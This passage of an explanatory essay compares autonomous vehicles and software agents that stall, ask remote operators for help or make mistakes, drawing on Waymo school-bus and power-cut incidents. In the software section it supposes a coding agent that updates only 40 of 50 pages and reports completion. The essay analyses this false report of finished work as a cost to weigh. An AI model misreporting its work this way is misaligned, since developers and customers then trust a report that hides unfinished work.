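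The car was right to pause, but the operator's answer led it to make a mistake. Markey's office cites the case as a reason to doubt the companies' assurance that their cars ignore dangerous advice. The case also weakens the argument that an agent can avoid mistakes by asking whenever it is unsure, because the operator sees the scene through the agent's cameras and may have only seconds to judge it.

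Wrongly answering "No" took the staff member no longer than the correct answer would have, so the workload was probably tiny. When a car passes a bus without sending remote staff a question, they do no work. The resulting work falls to the people who check the bus cameras, the district's lawyers, two federal agencies and the engineers who have to change the software. In the power cut, by contrast, the cars requested help, and remote staff received more questions than they could answer within the hour.

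The two problems also call for opposite changes. Waymo wanted its cars to cross dark junctions "more decisively" after the power cut, but it had to make them stay stopped for school buses. Lowering the threshold for driving on should reduce stalls but increase wrong moves, unless the cars also get better at judging the scene.

Human traffic control makes that judgment harder. During the power cut, police had to direct traffic at junctions by hand. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its cars in November 2026 because they had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Nothing links that recall to the changes made after the power cut, but correctly interpreting police signals matters more if cars cross dark junctions more readily.

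### Software agents that wait, hang or finish early

Stalls by software agents are underreported because, unlike stalled vehicles, they rarely obstruct anyone. The 695 cases that Wang and colleagues analysed are reported incidents, and people are far more likely to report a deleted database than a program that sat idle overnight, so the collection can't show whether software agents go wrong more often than they stall. Usage logs are a better guide to frequency, but a log that records only long periods of inactivity doesn't distinguish agents that need help from agents that are waiting for something else. Waymo's count of two-minute stops has the same weakness.

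Suppose a developer leaves a coding agent to update the 50 pages of a shop's website overnight. At 10 pm the agent asks for permission to install a program, and the developer sees the request at 8 am. The job is delayed by ten hours, but the developer has only a few seconds of extra work. If the agent instead hangs at 10 pm without a message, the delay is the same, but the developer also has to find out whether the agent is still running and which pages it has changed before restarting it.

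Suppose the agent updates 40 pages and reports that it has finished. It has left work undone, as in a lapse, but its report gives the developer a reason not to check. A customer may be the first to notice an old price, just as the school district, not Waymo's remote staff, documented the passes in Austin. Stopping early and reporting completion could require the least effort from the developer that night but the most a week later.

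A developer running ten agents faces the same problem as the remote staff, on a smaller scale. If an expired password stopped all ten, replacing it may restart them all. But if the agents stopped with unrelated questions, the developer has to answer each one separately, after recalling what that agent was doing.

An agent that asks for approval can still get the wrong answer, as the school bus case in Austin shows, and developers may stop reading requests that are nearly always harmless. If an agent asked only before actions that are hard to undo, it would interrupt less often, and developers would be more likely to read its requests carefully.
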